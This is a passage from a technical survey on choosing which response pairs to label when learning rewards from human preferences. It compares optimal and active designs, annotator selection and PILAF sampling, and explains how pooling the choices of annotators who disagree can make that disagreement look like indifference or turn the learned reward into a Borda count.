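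A design that suits one group can give a less precise estimate for the other. If annotators with a weight of −2 on religious content labelled the five pairs in the table in the same proportions, the variance of their estimated weight would be 3.4 times as large as for the group the design was made for.

### Dope and ODPO

Recent work on language models first applied these methods to learning rewards or rankings. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extended the equivalence theorem to lists of responses that annotators rank. Its method, Dope, finds the D-optimal distribution over lists and samples from it. At most k(k + 1)/2 lists need labels, however large the pool.

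Uniform sampling can be slow when a contrast is rare. Suppose only one of 2,000 prompts offers a contrast in some feature, and the other 1,999 offer the same contrast in another. With 1,000 labels, uniform sampling would allocate half a label to the rare contrast on average, whereas the optimal design would allocate 500.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested Dope on 2,000 questions from each of two preference datasets. On Nectar, Dope needed 150 rankings to match the closest competitor's result with 500. On Anthropic's data, it needed 300 comparisons instead of 1,000. The researchers simulated the answers from a linear choice model fitted to each dataset, so these reductions are for the case where that model is correct.

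Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, judged designs by simple regret. This is the reward a developer would lose by picking the response with the highest estimated reward instead of the truly best one, on the prompt where this loss is greatest. They proved upper and lower bounds for their method, ODPO, that match up to constants and logarithmic factors. They also pointed out that a developer learns little from comparing two excellent but similar responses, and more from comparing one of them with a worse response from a different part of the feature space.

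Both methods leave p(1 − p) out of the design, which removes the need to guess the weights. The justification is that the features and weights are bounded in size, so that no reward gap exceeds 2. p(1 − p) then lies between 0.105 and 0.25, and ignoring it can misstate the information in a pair by a factor of at most 2.4. If reward gaps could reach 5, that factor could be as large as 38.

### Designing for the trained policy

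A choice of which pairs to label, or design, can give accurate reward estimates in directions that don't affect what the language model writes. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) therefore judge a design by the policy that results. They propose generating many responses per prompt, since these are cheap, and labelling only selected pairs. The developer then trains a policy with DPO. The policy's loss is how far its average reward, minus the KL penalty, falls below that of the best possible policy.

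Their criterion, tr(I Σ⁺), belongs to the prediction-weighted family. In the linear case, Σ is β² times the average of d dᵀ over the design, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The pseudoinverse Σ⁺ inverts Σ only in the directions that the design covers. The matrix I is the covariance of the features among the responses a policy would write to a prompt, averaged over prompts. It is large in directions where the policy's likely responses differ, and errors in those directions change which responses the policy favours.

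If e is the error in the policy's parameters, the loss is at most a constant times eᵀI e, and the average of e eᵀ is at most a constant times Σ⁺/n. Together these give the upper bound on the loss, a constant times tr(I Σ⁺)/n, once n is large enough. Han and colleagues also prove that no method of training on the same labels can achieve a loss, averaged over a prior for the true parameters, below a constant times tr(I Σ⁺)/n. A design that makes the trace small is therefore good for DPO, and changing the training method cannot make up for a large trace.

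Here too, the constants hide the factor p(1 − p). With one linear feature, the criterion always selects the largest available difference, so it would select a difference of 8 over one of 2.4, even though the larger difference gives only a twentieth as much information. The criterion suits pools with modest reward gaps.

The theorem also assumes that each prompt's candidates differ in every identifiable direction, meaning every direction spanned by the pool's feature differences. Each prompt therefore needs at least one more response than there are directions, which would be hundreds or thousands of responses for a language model's features. The guarantee does not strictly cover ordinary datasets with two or eight responses per prompt, though the design can still be computed and tested on them.

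To avoid guessing the best policy in advance, the developer calculates both matrices at the reference policy. A second theorem shows that the resulting design is nearly optimal if the best policy's parameters are close enough to the reference policy's. That assumption is natural for RLHF, since the KL penalty is meant to keep the two policies close.

### Results in simulation and on language models

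In their first simulation, Han and colleagues gave each response its own score and made the rewards similar. The design based on the reference policy did almost as well as one based on the true parameters, and uniform sampling needed more labels. Sampling both responses from the reference policy did badly and hardly improved with more labels.

That last rule closely resembles the common practice of sampling two responses from the model and asking which is better. It fails when the model produces a few responses most of the time. Suppose it writes one response 60% of the time and another 38%, with eight others sharing the remaining 2%. If the developer draws two different responses this way, 94% of the labels compare the two most common ones. The developer soon learns which of those two annotators prefer, but learns little about the other eight, one of which may be the best.

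A second simulation used 200 prompts with 16 candidates each and 12 features. The policy loss was 4–44% lower than with Dope and 58–61% lower than with ActiveDPO restricted to one batch. The 4% reduction suggests that weighting directions by their effect on the policy sometimes adds little to a good D-optimal design. The comparison with ActiveDPO is less informative because the single batch prevented it from choosing new pairs as labels came in, as it is designed to do.

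Two further tests involved training real language models. In the first, Han and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the reward. They could label 175 pairs. In one version, they chose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two responses. In the other, they chose one of the 28 possible pairs of responses for each of 175 prompts. Both versions gave more reward for a given KL divergence than taking the first prompts or the first two responses.

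The second test used the language model Pythia-2.8B and 160,800 existing pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. When 50% or 60% of the pairs were selected, a GPT-4.1 judge preferred policies trained on the designed selection more often than those trained on the baseline selection, at all three sampling temperatures.

These tests show that the method can still help when it uses a language model's internal features, but the baselines were weak. Neither test included Dope. The baseline in the Anthropic test was the first half, or first 60%, of the file, which might over-represent one kind of data if the file is not in random order. A random selection would have been a fairer comparison. Han and colleagues also trained the reference model on the preferred responses from the whole training set, so the selection relied on information from the labels.

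### Contrasts that the pool or the features lack

A design only reweights the pairs in the pool, so it cannot add a missing contrast, and the calculation may not reveal the gap. Han and colleagues define the identifiable directions from the pool itself, so their criterion excludes any contrast that no pair contains. Their software also adds a small constant to the information matrix so that it can always be inverted, which keeps the result finite even when the pool lacks a direction. A developer should therefore first check the rank of the pool's feature differences and compare the directions they span with the disagreements that matter.

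Compressing the features can remove a contrast that the pool contains. For the Anthropic test, Han and colleagues reduced each response to 128 features by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation. If only a few responses mention religion, the direction that distinguishes them may vary too little to be kept, and the design would then have no basis for prioritizing those responses.

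Optimal designs also tend to skip pairs that could show that the model is wrong. The zero-weight design for the running example never uses D, because a linear reward places D exactly halfway between B and E. Only comparisons with D would reveal the failure of linearity described earlier, in which annotators prefer D to both B and E. Reserving some of the budget for such pairs makes the estimates slightly less precise but lets the developer test the assumption the design depends on.

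## Choosing each comparison in the light of earlier answers

A fixed design selects every pair before the first label arrives, when the developer knows least about the rewards. Active preference learning selects pairs in stages, using the answers received so far. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards, scores every available pair by how useful an answer would be, and sends the best pair to an annotator. It then multiplies the probability of each reward by the probability of the annotator's answer under that reward, rescales the results to sum to one, and scores the pairs again. Developers usually send pairs in batches because annotators work in parallel and retraining takes time.

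### Four scoring rules

Let p be the probability that the first response in a pair wins under one particular reward, and let P be the average of p over the current distribution. The entropy h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty of an answer in bits. It is 1 when both responses are equally likely to win and 0 when the winner is certain.

| Rule | Score for a pair |
|---|---|
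| Predictive uncertainty | h(P) |
| Volume removal | min(P, 1 − P) |
| Information gain | h(P) − average of h(p) |
| Sequential D-optimality | p̂(1 − p̂) · dᵀM⁻¹d |

Predictive uncertainty favours the pair whose answer is hardest to predict. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues introduced volume removal in robotics in 2017 to learn how people want a car to drive. If P is the predicted probability that the first response wins, the update removes a share 1 − P of the total probability before rescaling when it wins, and a share P when it loses. The rule picks the pair for which the smaller of these two shares is largest. With Bradley–Terry answers, it therefore ranks pairs exactly as predictive uncertainty does and also gives two identical responses the top score, a flaw that Erdem Bıyık and colleagues later pointed out.

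Information gain corrects this by subtracting the uncertainty that would remain even if the reward were known. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, start from the expected drop in the entropy of the distribution over rewards. Computing this drop directly would mean updating the distribution once for every possible answer to every possible question, but they show that it equals h(P) minus the average of h(p), which needs only the current distribution. Information gain is highest for pairs on which the candidate rewards make confident but contradictory predictions.

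Sequential D-optimality replaces the full distribution over weights with a current estimate of them, which gives p̂, and the information matrix M of the labels collected so far. Adding a pair multiplies the determinant of M by 1 plus the pair's score. If the distribution over weights is roughly normal, its entropy falls by half the logarithm of that factor, so the rule approximately maximizes information gain.

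The best comparison under this rule changes as answers come in. While the estimated weight on religious content is 0, comparing B with E scores four times as high as comparing B with D, because the feature difference is twice as large. Once the estimate reaches 2, annotators' choices between B and E are so predictable that comparing B with D scores about 1.5 times as high as comparing B with E.

### What one answer is worth

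Suppose the developer knows that the weights on length and warmth are 1, and that all annotators share one weight on religious content, which is equally likely to be +2 or −2. Before anyone answers, P is 50% for B and D, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. If the weight were known, D would win either 88% or 12% of the time, and the entropy would be 0.53 bits. One answer therefore gives about 0.47 bits of information about the weight. The table compares three pairs, before any answers and after one annotator has chosen D over B.

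| Pair | Uncertainty at first | Information gain at first | Uncertainty after one vote for D | Information gain after one vote for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B and D | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| B and E | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

All three pairs have the same predictive uncertainty at first. After one vote, a rule that selects the most uncertain pair would choose A and B, on which annotators split evenly whatever the weight on religious content is, and it would keep choosing that pair for the rest of the budget. Houlsby and colleagues describe the same behaviour in classification, where the rule repeatedly selects noisy points near the decision boundary.

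The calculation changes if the developer already knows that half the population has a weight of +2 and half has −2, and each answer comes from a new person. The next person then picks D with probability 50% regardless of what earlier people chose, and the answer adds no information about the population. It still provides 0.47 bits about the person who gave it, but these are useful only if the developer will question or serve that person again.

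### How a division gets recorded as indifference

Suppose the population is evenly split, but the algorithm assumes that everyone shares a single weight. Its initial distribution for that weight is normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. The first answer comparing B and D is expected to provide about 0.33 bits of information about the weight. Half the annotators then choose D and half choose B, so the distribution narrows around zero. After about 70 answers, its standard deviation is 0.24 and the next answer is expected to provide only 0.01 bits. The distribution then places nearly all its probability between −0.5 and 0.5, although no annotator's weight lies in that range.

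If the developer stops asking once the expected gain falls to 0.01 bits, they record a real disagreement as indifference. Without a stopping rule, the algorithm shifts its labels towards features it is less sure about. The expected gain doesn't reflect the disagreement, because the algorithm computes it assuming one shared weight, and under that assumption 70 evenly split answers are strong evidence that the weight is zero.

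A developer who chose pairs at random would fit the same weight of zero, but would have more relevant data to reanalyze later. Seven of the ten pairs in the running example differ in religious content, so about 7,000 of 10,000 random labels would bear on the disputed feature. If the developer had recorded who gave each label, a later analysis could find the split among labelers.

The rule proposed in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* would fail in the opposite way. It is designed only to identify the better response in each pair, and it scores a pair by the width of the confidence interval for the reward gap minus the size of the estimated gap. This reduces the number of labels needed when gaps differ in size. If each of d features has its own comparison, and every gap is 1 except one small gap ε, the number of labels grows roughly like d + 1/ε², compared with d/ε² for a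 rule that measures every gap equally well. But the guarantees require every gap to be nonzero. Merging the answers of an evenly split population produces a gap of exactly zero, so the confidence interval never excludes zero, and the rule uses all its remaining labels on ties once the other pairs are settled.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns in general terms that a mismatch between people's preferences and the assumed class of models can affect how well active elicitation works. The mismatch matters more here than with random selection because active elicitation also uses the wrong model to choose which data to collect.

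### Tests with simulated annotators

In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove that choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a loss that does not shrink. In their example, all but one of N prompts have the same feature difference, and there are far fewer than N labels. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, there is at least a 98% chance that sampling misses the odd prompt and that every annotator picks the better response. The fitted reward is then higher for the wrong response to the odd prompt, and choosing that response loses about 9 units of reward. That is the worst-case loss, and the average over all 10,000 prompts is about 0.001.

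Their method, active preference optimization (APO), picks the pair with the largest dᵀM⁻¹d, and the guaranteed bound on its worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels. They tested it on GPT-2 and film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the labels. Reward models trained on 5% of the 5,000 available pairs were more accurate when APO chose those pairs than models trained on a random 40%. A policy trained with 10% of the pairs, also chosen by APO, beat one trained with the random 40% by 60 to 40.

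They found the same 60–40 advantage with Gemma-2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, though they had built the training set to contain more close calls than the original data, which makes careful selection more valuable.

These results provide little evidence about adaptivity. To save computation, the version that Das and colleagues tested leaves p(1 − p) out of M. The choice of pairs then depends only on the features, not the answers, so a developer could have listed all the questions in advance. The experiments show that spreading labels over varied features can beat random selection, which is an argument for a fixed design.

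The comparison of selection rules by Shen and colleagues, described earlier, provides better evidence on adaptivity because its D-optimal rule uses current predictions and recomputes the features as the reward model learns. They tested eight rules on three language models, choosing between 125 and 1,000 pairs per round from 20,000 candidates. The D-optimal rules performed better with smaller batches, where more earlier answers informed each choice. The other rules showed no clear trend.

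BatchBALD, a batch version of information gain, did worse than D-optimality, even though the two rules have nearly the same goal. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because BatchBALD must place distributions over all the weights of a neural network, whereas their method needs a distribution only for the last layer. So how well a method approximates the distribution over the weights can matter more than which criterion it uses.

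### Choosing the annotator as well

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the pair and the annotator together. Each annotator has a reliability b for each type of question, which multiplies the reward gap, and the score becomes

b² · p̂(1 − p̂) · dᵀM⁻¹d, with p̂ = s(b · w·d).

They prove that the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative. In the running example, an annotator with a weight of +2 and a reliability of 1 chooses E over B 98% of the time. An annotator half as reliable chooses E 88% of the time, but each of their answers carries about 1.5 times as much information about the weight, because their occasional errors reveal the size of the gap. For B and D, where the gap is smaller, the more reliable annotator is more informative.

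In simulations with 1,000 labels, the average error in the estimated weights was 1.25 when the algorithm chose both the pair and the annotator, 1.48 when it chose only the pair, 2.16 when it chose only the annotator and 3.30 when it chose neither. The simulated annotators followed the assumed model exactly.

The test on real preferences used 42,306 comparisons built from the scores that PRISM participants gave to models' responses. Liu and colleagues sorted participants into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics, estimated each group's reliability on each topic, and selected 5,000 labels using features from Gemma-7B. They repeated this on 20 random splits of the data. On the easy part of AlpacaEval, an outside benchmark, the resulting reward models picked the better response 90.6% of the time, compared with 79.0% for random selection. They also had each reward model choose among the two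 to four responses to each PRISM question. The table gives the average score that people gave to the chosen responses.

| What the algorithm chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair and annotator | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotator only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Pair only, D-optimal with p(1 − p) | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Pair only, D-optimal without p(1 − p) | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Pair only, APO | 66.2 | 66.1 |
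| Neither (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both beat random selection by 1.0 and 0.5 points, differences that were statistically significant but small. Choosing only the pair did about the same as random selection or slightly worse, and APO did clearly worse. In the simulation, by contrast, choosing pairs gave most of the benefit. One plausible reason is that real participants don't share a single linear reward, so pairs that are optimal under that assumption lose their advantage.

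Selecting annotators could make the problem of divided preferences worse. In this model, everyone has the same reward and reliability cannot fall below zero. If 70% of annotators have a weight of +2 on religious content and 30% have −2, a reliability of zero best fits the minority's answers on pairs that differ only in religion. Their score is then also zero, so the algorithm stops asking them about the subject on which they disagree with the majority.

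### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that active selection gave little or no benefit over random selection in online DPO, where the policy generates new responses during training and learns from labels on them. The paper attributes this to the variety of responses the policy already produces and to how much modern base models have learned before preference training. Active selection can add little if any random batch already contains most of the useful variation.

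The experiments covered small models and one selection method, which picks prompts by entropy and then filters pairs by the predicted reward margin. Shen and colleagues had also found that rules based on entropy or margins performed worse than D-optimality, so the result is better evidence against those rules than against active selection in general. Still, together with the PRISM results, it suggests that a developer should run a random baseline before adopting a more complicated method. Even if that baseline does well on average, its labels may still miss rare contrasts.

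### Asking for new responses

The methods so far choose from existing pairs. An adaptive procedure can also change the support by using earlier answers to decide which new responses to generate. For example, a developer could keep requesting warm, secular messages of different lengths until the like-minded annotators split evenly between E and one of the new messages, G, which a fixed pool of five responses would not contain.

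Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, automate a different version of this idea. Half the time, their method samples both responses from the current policy π. Otherwise, it samples one response from a version of π pushed further from the reference policy π_ref, proportional to π · (π/π_ref)^β, and the other from a version pulled back towards π_ref, proportional to π · (π/π_ref)^(−β). They prove that training on these labelled pairs with DPO moves the policy in nearly the direction that most increases the true reward minus the KL penalty. Generating a pair takes about 1.5 times as much computation as generating an ordinary one, but labelling it costs the same.

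The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Anthropic's prompts, with another reward model as the annotator and β = 0.1. The table shows results from the second round of training when labels arrived in large rounds. The last column is the reward minus β times the KL divergence.

| Sampling method | Reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses from the policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
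| Best and worst of eight, as scored by the policy's DPO reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| One from the policy, one from the reference | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |

PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training, and so about 40% fewer labels. When labels arrived at every training step, the gap was smaller (−6.42 against −6.77 for the next best method). The same reward model gave the labels and scored the results, so the experiment shows that PILAF learns one consistent set of preferences quickly.

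PILAF adds few responses of a kind that both the policy and the reference model rarely write. If each mentions religion in 4% of condolence messages, so do the two altered versions. Even if the policy's rate has risen to 8% while the reference's is still 4%, the altered versions write religious messages about 8.6% and 7.5% of the time. Getting more religious messages requires asking for religious content or for diverse values, as in the Community Alignment study.

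### Features missing from the representation

No scoring rule can direct labels towards a difference the features omit. If the representation in the running example records length and warmth but not religious content, B, D and E have identical features, and d = 0 for any pair of them. Information gain and D-optimality both score these pairs at zero, so the algorithm never selects them for labelling.

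Random selection would send some of these comparisons to annotators. The like-minded annotators would choose D over B 88% of the time, on a pair for which the model must predict an even split, and the developer would know that something was missing. A real language model's representation is much richer than two features, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on embeddings that carry the relevant signal, and they say that embeddings good for generating text may differ from those that best capture human values. Requesting a new response from a generator doesn't help if the representation maps it to the same point as an old one.

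### Reusing labels that another model selected

Preference datasets are often reused to train new reward models. If a new model can reproduce the true choice rates on every selected pair, the uneven selection does not bias it as the data grows, because the algorithm picked each pair before seeing the answer. The usual confidence intervals are less reliable, since many assume that no question depended on an earlier answer. For this reason, the main algorithm in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* ends by asking all its selected questions again and fitting the final reward only to the new answers, which roughly doubles the labels needed in that stage.

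If the new model cannot reproduce the choice rates, its weights depend on which comparisons the old model selected. In the earlier case where annotators prefer D to both B and E by a reward gap of 1, a linear model trained mostly on comparisons of B and D would learn a weight near +1 on religious content, while one trained mostly on comparisons of D and E would learn a weight near −1, even though the same people answered honestly in both cases. A more flexible model could learn their preferences, but not if the first model had dropped D from the comparisons because D looked redundant under a linear reward.

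Reweighting can correct uneven selection only for pairs that had some chance of being chosen. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring pair gives every other pair a probability of zero at that step, so there are no labels for those pairs to reweight. A developer can avoid this by drawing a fixed share of pairs at random and recording the selection probabilities. With ten possible pairs and a tenth of the comparisons drawn at random, every pair has at least a 1% chance at each step, and a later analyst can recover an evenly weighted dataset while giving no label a weight above ten.

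## Interpreting disagreement when two-way choices are pooled

Opposite preferences can cancel when a developer pools the answers, merging them without recording who gave each one. In the running example, where half the annotators have a weight of +2 on religious content and half have −2, D beats B in

0.5 · s(2) + 0.5 · s(−2) = 0.5

of the comparisons, just as it would if nobody cared about religious content.

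### Why opposite preferences cancel

Comparing B with E, which differ more, would not help. This follows from a short derivation that uses only the Bradley–Terry model and a linear reward. Let f(w) be the share of annotators with weights w. For a pair with feature difference d, the pooled choice rate is

P(d) = ∫ f(w) s(w·d) dw.

The function s(t) − 1/2 is odd, which means that changing the sign of t changes only the sign of the result. Matching each w with its mirror image −w therefore gives

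P(d) − 1/2 = ½ ∫ [f(w) − f(−w)] [s(w·d) − 1/2] dw.

The pooled rates depend on the population only through f(w) − f(−w). If equal numbers of people have weights w and −w, the two groups contribute nothing to this difference, no matter which pairs they compare or how many labels they give.

The same thing happens when the two sides are unequal. Suppose all the pairs differ only in religious content. A population with 60% of people at +2 and 40% at −2 then gives exactly the same pooled rates as one with 20% at +2 and 80% who don't care, even though only the first includes people who dislike religious messages.

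### Clues from features that everyone likes

With several features, an annotator's mirror image has the opposite weight on every feature. Everyone in the running example likes both length and warmth, so no annotator has a mirror image in the population, and the cancellation is complete only for some pairs.

It is incomplete for C and D. C beats D 27% of the time among annotators who like religious content and 95% among those who dislike it, or 61% overall. If nobody cared about religious content, D would be as good as B, and C would beat D 73% of the time. Pooled choices can therefore contain evidence that annotators are divided. In principle, sufficiently varied pairs determine the whole distribution of weights if the weights are bounded and everyone has a positive weight on warmth, because f(−w) is then zero wherever f(w) is positive.

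That argument holds only if the curve is exactly logistic and the reward is exactly linear. No set of scores can fit the example's three pooled rates of 73% for C over B, 50% for B over D and 61% for C over D. But a single shared reward can fit them if annotators attend less closely to the comparison of C and D, which Xing's model represents with a multiplier of 0.45. Xing points out that a Bayesian prior or a larger reward model is no better than extra labels at distinguishing such explanations.

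Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use this kind of evidence to detect "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Their method fits a distribution of utilities to each response instead of a single score. They tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variance in fitted utility when they trained on only the helpfulness labels, 77% with only the harmlessness labels and 53% with both kinds together. The method can therefore flag a dataset with conflicting standards, but it cannot distinguish conflict between people from conflict within them, since random error also counts as hidden context.

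### Near pairs and far pairs

When opposite preferences do not cancel completely, the pairs on the support determine which summary of the population the developer learns. Suppose the compared responses differ only in religious content, on which 70% of annotators have a weight of +1 and 30% have a weight of −4. The average weight is −0.5, but most people's weight is positive. The table, calculated from the model with unlimited labels, shows what a developer would find if every pair differed in religious content by the same amount.

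| Difference in religious content | How often the more religious response wins | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.8% | −0.48 |
| 0.5 | 47.1% | −0.23 |
| 1 | 51.7% | +0.07 |
| 3 | 66.7% | +0.23 |
| 10 | 70.0% | +0.08 |

For small reward gaps, the logistic curve is almost a straight line, s(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4, so the pooled rate is about 1/2 plus d/4 times the average weight and reflects the average intensity of preference. For large gaps, each person almost always picks the response they prefer, so the pooled rate approaches 70%, the share of people whose weight is positive, and no longer depends on how strong their preferences are. At a difference of about d = 0.85, the two effects balance and the pooled rate is 1/2, which makes the population look indifferent.

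In a mixed dataset, the far pairs largely determine the fitted weight. Making it negative would take more than 400 pairs with a difference of 0.1 for every pair with a difference of 3. It also takes about 6,800 labels at a difference of 0.1 for the pooled rate to be two standard errors below 50%, but fewer than 40 at a difference of 3 for it to be two standard errors above. Annotators may also fail to notice a difference as small as 0.1, in which case labels on the near pairs would provide no information about their preferences.

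This affects the earlier advice on choosing pairs. For a population that shares a weight of 1, the most informative difference is 2.4. If a developer used that difference here and pooled the answers, the fitted weight would be +0.24. A design chosen to measure one shared weight efficiently can thus lead the developer to unintentionally count how many people favor each side.

The Bradley–Terry model measures each person's reward, and so the "intensity" of their preference, in units of that person's own inconsistency. Someone with a weight of −4 might care four times as much as someone with a weight of +1, or might just answer more carefully. Either way, averaging the weights gives more influence to consistent annotators.

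### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that if a developer pools unlimited labels on pairs drawn uniformly at random and fits a separate score to each response, the scores rank the responses by their average win rate against the others. This is the same ranking that the Borda count, a voting rule, produces.

The proof uses the condition that the best-fitting scores satisfy. For each response a,

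Σ [s(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b)] = 0,

where the sum runs over every other response b and p(a, b) is the pooled rate at which a beats b. In other words, each response's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins. Since all responses face the same opponents, one with more wins needs a higher score.

The theorem gives a surprising ranking in the running example. The last column of the table adds two short, cold, secular responses with a reward of 0 for everyone.

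| Response | Average reward | Average win rate among the five | Average win rate with two poor responses added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 44% | 54% |
| B | 1 | 44% | 54% |
| C | 2 | 65% | 73% |
| D | 1 | 47% | 52% |
| E | 1 | 49% | 50% |

Among the original five responses, E is the most divisive and ranks second. Half the annotators love it and half dislike it, so it wins about half its comparisons against any other response. That is a good result against C but a bad one against a poor response. Adding the two poor responses therefore moves E below A, B and D, although no annotator's preferences have changed.

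*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to DPO and to responses drawn from any distribution. It shows that the ranking can depend on that distribution even with unlimited data on every pair. In one example, two responses swap ranks when a third response's share of the candidates rises from 2% to 4%. In another, one group strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over deep support.

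Shirali and colleagues tested how often the candidate distribution matters, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They estimated each respondent group's reward for each answer option and calculated the choices those rewards would produce. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. For half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the probability between options was enough to change the ranking. A developer would need to know each group's rewards to tell which rankings depend on the candidate distribution.

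The theorem does not cover some of the methods described earlier. It requires every response to be compared with the same mix of other responses, but optimal and adaptive designs deliberately vary that mix. It also requires a separate score for each response. A linear reward with a few features has to match only the average features of the winners, so it may not rank responses by their win rates.

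The Borda result is consistent with the near and far pairs. With only two responses, the Borda winner is the one chosen more often, which is the less religious response when the difference is 0.1 and the more religious one when it is 3. The winner changes because people sometimes choose the response they like less, and do so more often when the difference is small. If everyone always chose their preferred response, the more religious one would win 70% of the time at any difference. A response's Borda count would then be its average percentile in people's rankings, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show, so a stronger dislike would lower the count only if it moved the response down someone's ranking.

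Random errors are therefore the only evidence in these data of how strongly people prefer one response to another. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that a developer could recover one person's utilities, up to a constant, from many of that person's noisy answers. Pooled answers come from different people, each of whom may have answered only once, so the developer cannot group the answers by person and do the same.

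### Why pooled choices cannot guarantee the average reward

Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn to rank responses by average reward from anonymous choices if there are at least two responses and two types of annotator. Their result depends on different assumptions from the finding that near pairs measure the average weight, so it does not contradict that finding.

In the theorem, "learning" means doing better than chance with a limited number of labels, where the limit may depend on the average rewards but not on how individual rewards vary around them. One of the proofs starts with any population, multiplies the non-indifferent people's rewards by γ, cuts their share of the population to 1/γ of what it was, and fills the gap with indifferent people. The average reward stays the same, but as γ grows, the pooled choices become almost indistinguishable from coin flips.

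If the 30% of the 70–30 population with a weight of −4 are replaced by 3% with a weight of −40 and 27% who don't care, the average weight is still −0.5. But in near pairs with a difference of 0.1, the more religious response now wins 50.3% of the time, and the fitted weight is positive. To recover the average, the developer has to shrink the difference to 0.01, where detecting the deviation from 50% takes about 680,000 labels, compared with 6,800 for the original population at 0.1. Some difference is small enough to recover the average if the reward is linear and the developer knows a limit on people's weights, but the theorem assumes neither.

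Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled choices rank responses by average reward when people's deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses and the distribution meets a mild condition. In the running example, the deviations are not identically distributed, because everyone agrees about A, B and C but not about D and E.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study what a developer gains by asking each person the same question several times. They assume bounded utilities and a known logistic curve, but no features. If Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two options, the number of repeats needed per person grows like log(1/Δ). One of their estimators gives someone who chooses the first response k times out of n an estimated gap of

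H(k) − H(n − k), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

In the 70–30 population, with a difference of 1 in religious content, the expected average of these estimates has the wrong sign until each person has answered five times. Even then it is barely negative, so a developer would need more repeats or a great many people. Existing data fall well short. Aiyer and Shao note that a Chatbot Arena dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

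It is debatable whether a developer should want the average reward. Shirali and colleagues argue for it partly because each group's reward includes an arbitrary constant. Adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which response is best for the worst-off group, but it leaves the ranking by average reward unchanged. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example that supports counting how strongly people feel, in which a college admissions chatbot learns to leave out information about grants for low-income students because most users are well off and find that information slightly annoying. They also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

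### Three quantities behind one choice rate

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask what a pooled rate shows without assuming Bradley–Terry or any other reward model. For each annotator, let m be the probability of preferring the first response minus the probability of preferring the second. These probabilities need not add up to 1, because the annotator may consider the responses tied or incomparable, or may not want to answer. The paper defines three quantities for each pair:

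- Aggregate preference, μ, is the average of m across annotators.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m between annotators.
- Non-binary mass, α, is the average probability of having no strict preference.

If annotators have to choose, and those without a preference pick at random, the first response wins with probability (1 + μ)/2. The pooled rate therefore determines μ. The other two quantities can take any values of zero or more that satisfy

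α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

After an even split, μ is 0, and τ and α can have any values that add up to at most 1. The limits are much tighter when the result is lopsided. If one response wins 98% of the time, α is at most 0.04 and τ is at most 0.08, so the developer can rule out a large division without asking more questions.

These four populations would all split evenly between D and B:

| Population | τ | α | Two people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees |
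|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards D or B at random each time | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| The running example | 0.58 | 0 | 50% | 21% |
| Half always prefer D and half always prefer B | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

### Asking the same person twice

The last column of the table shows how repeated questions distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. We code a choice of D as +1 and a choice of B as −1. If a person's two answers are independent given their preferences, the average product of the answers is that person's m². Averaging over people and subtracting μ² leaves the variance of m, so the covariance between first and second answers is τ.

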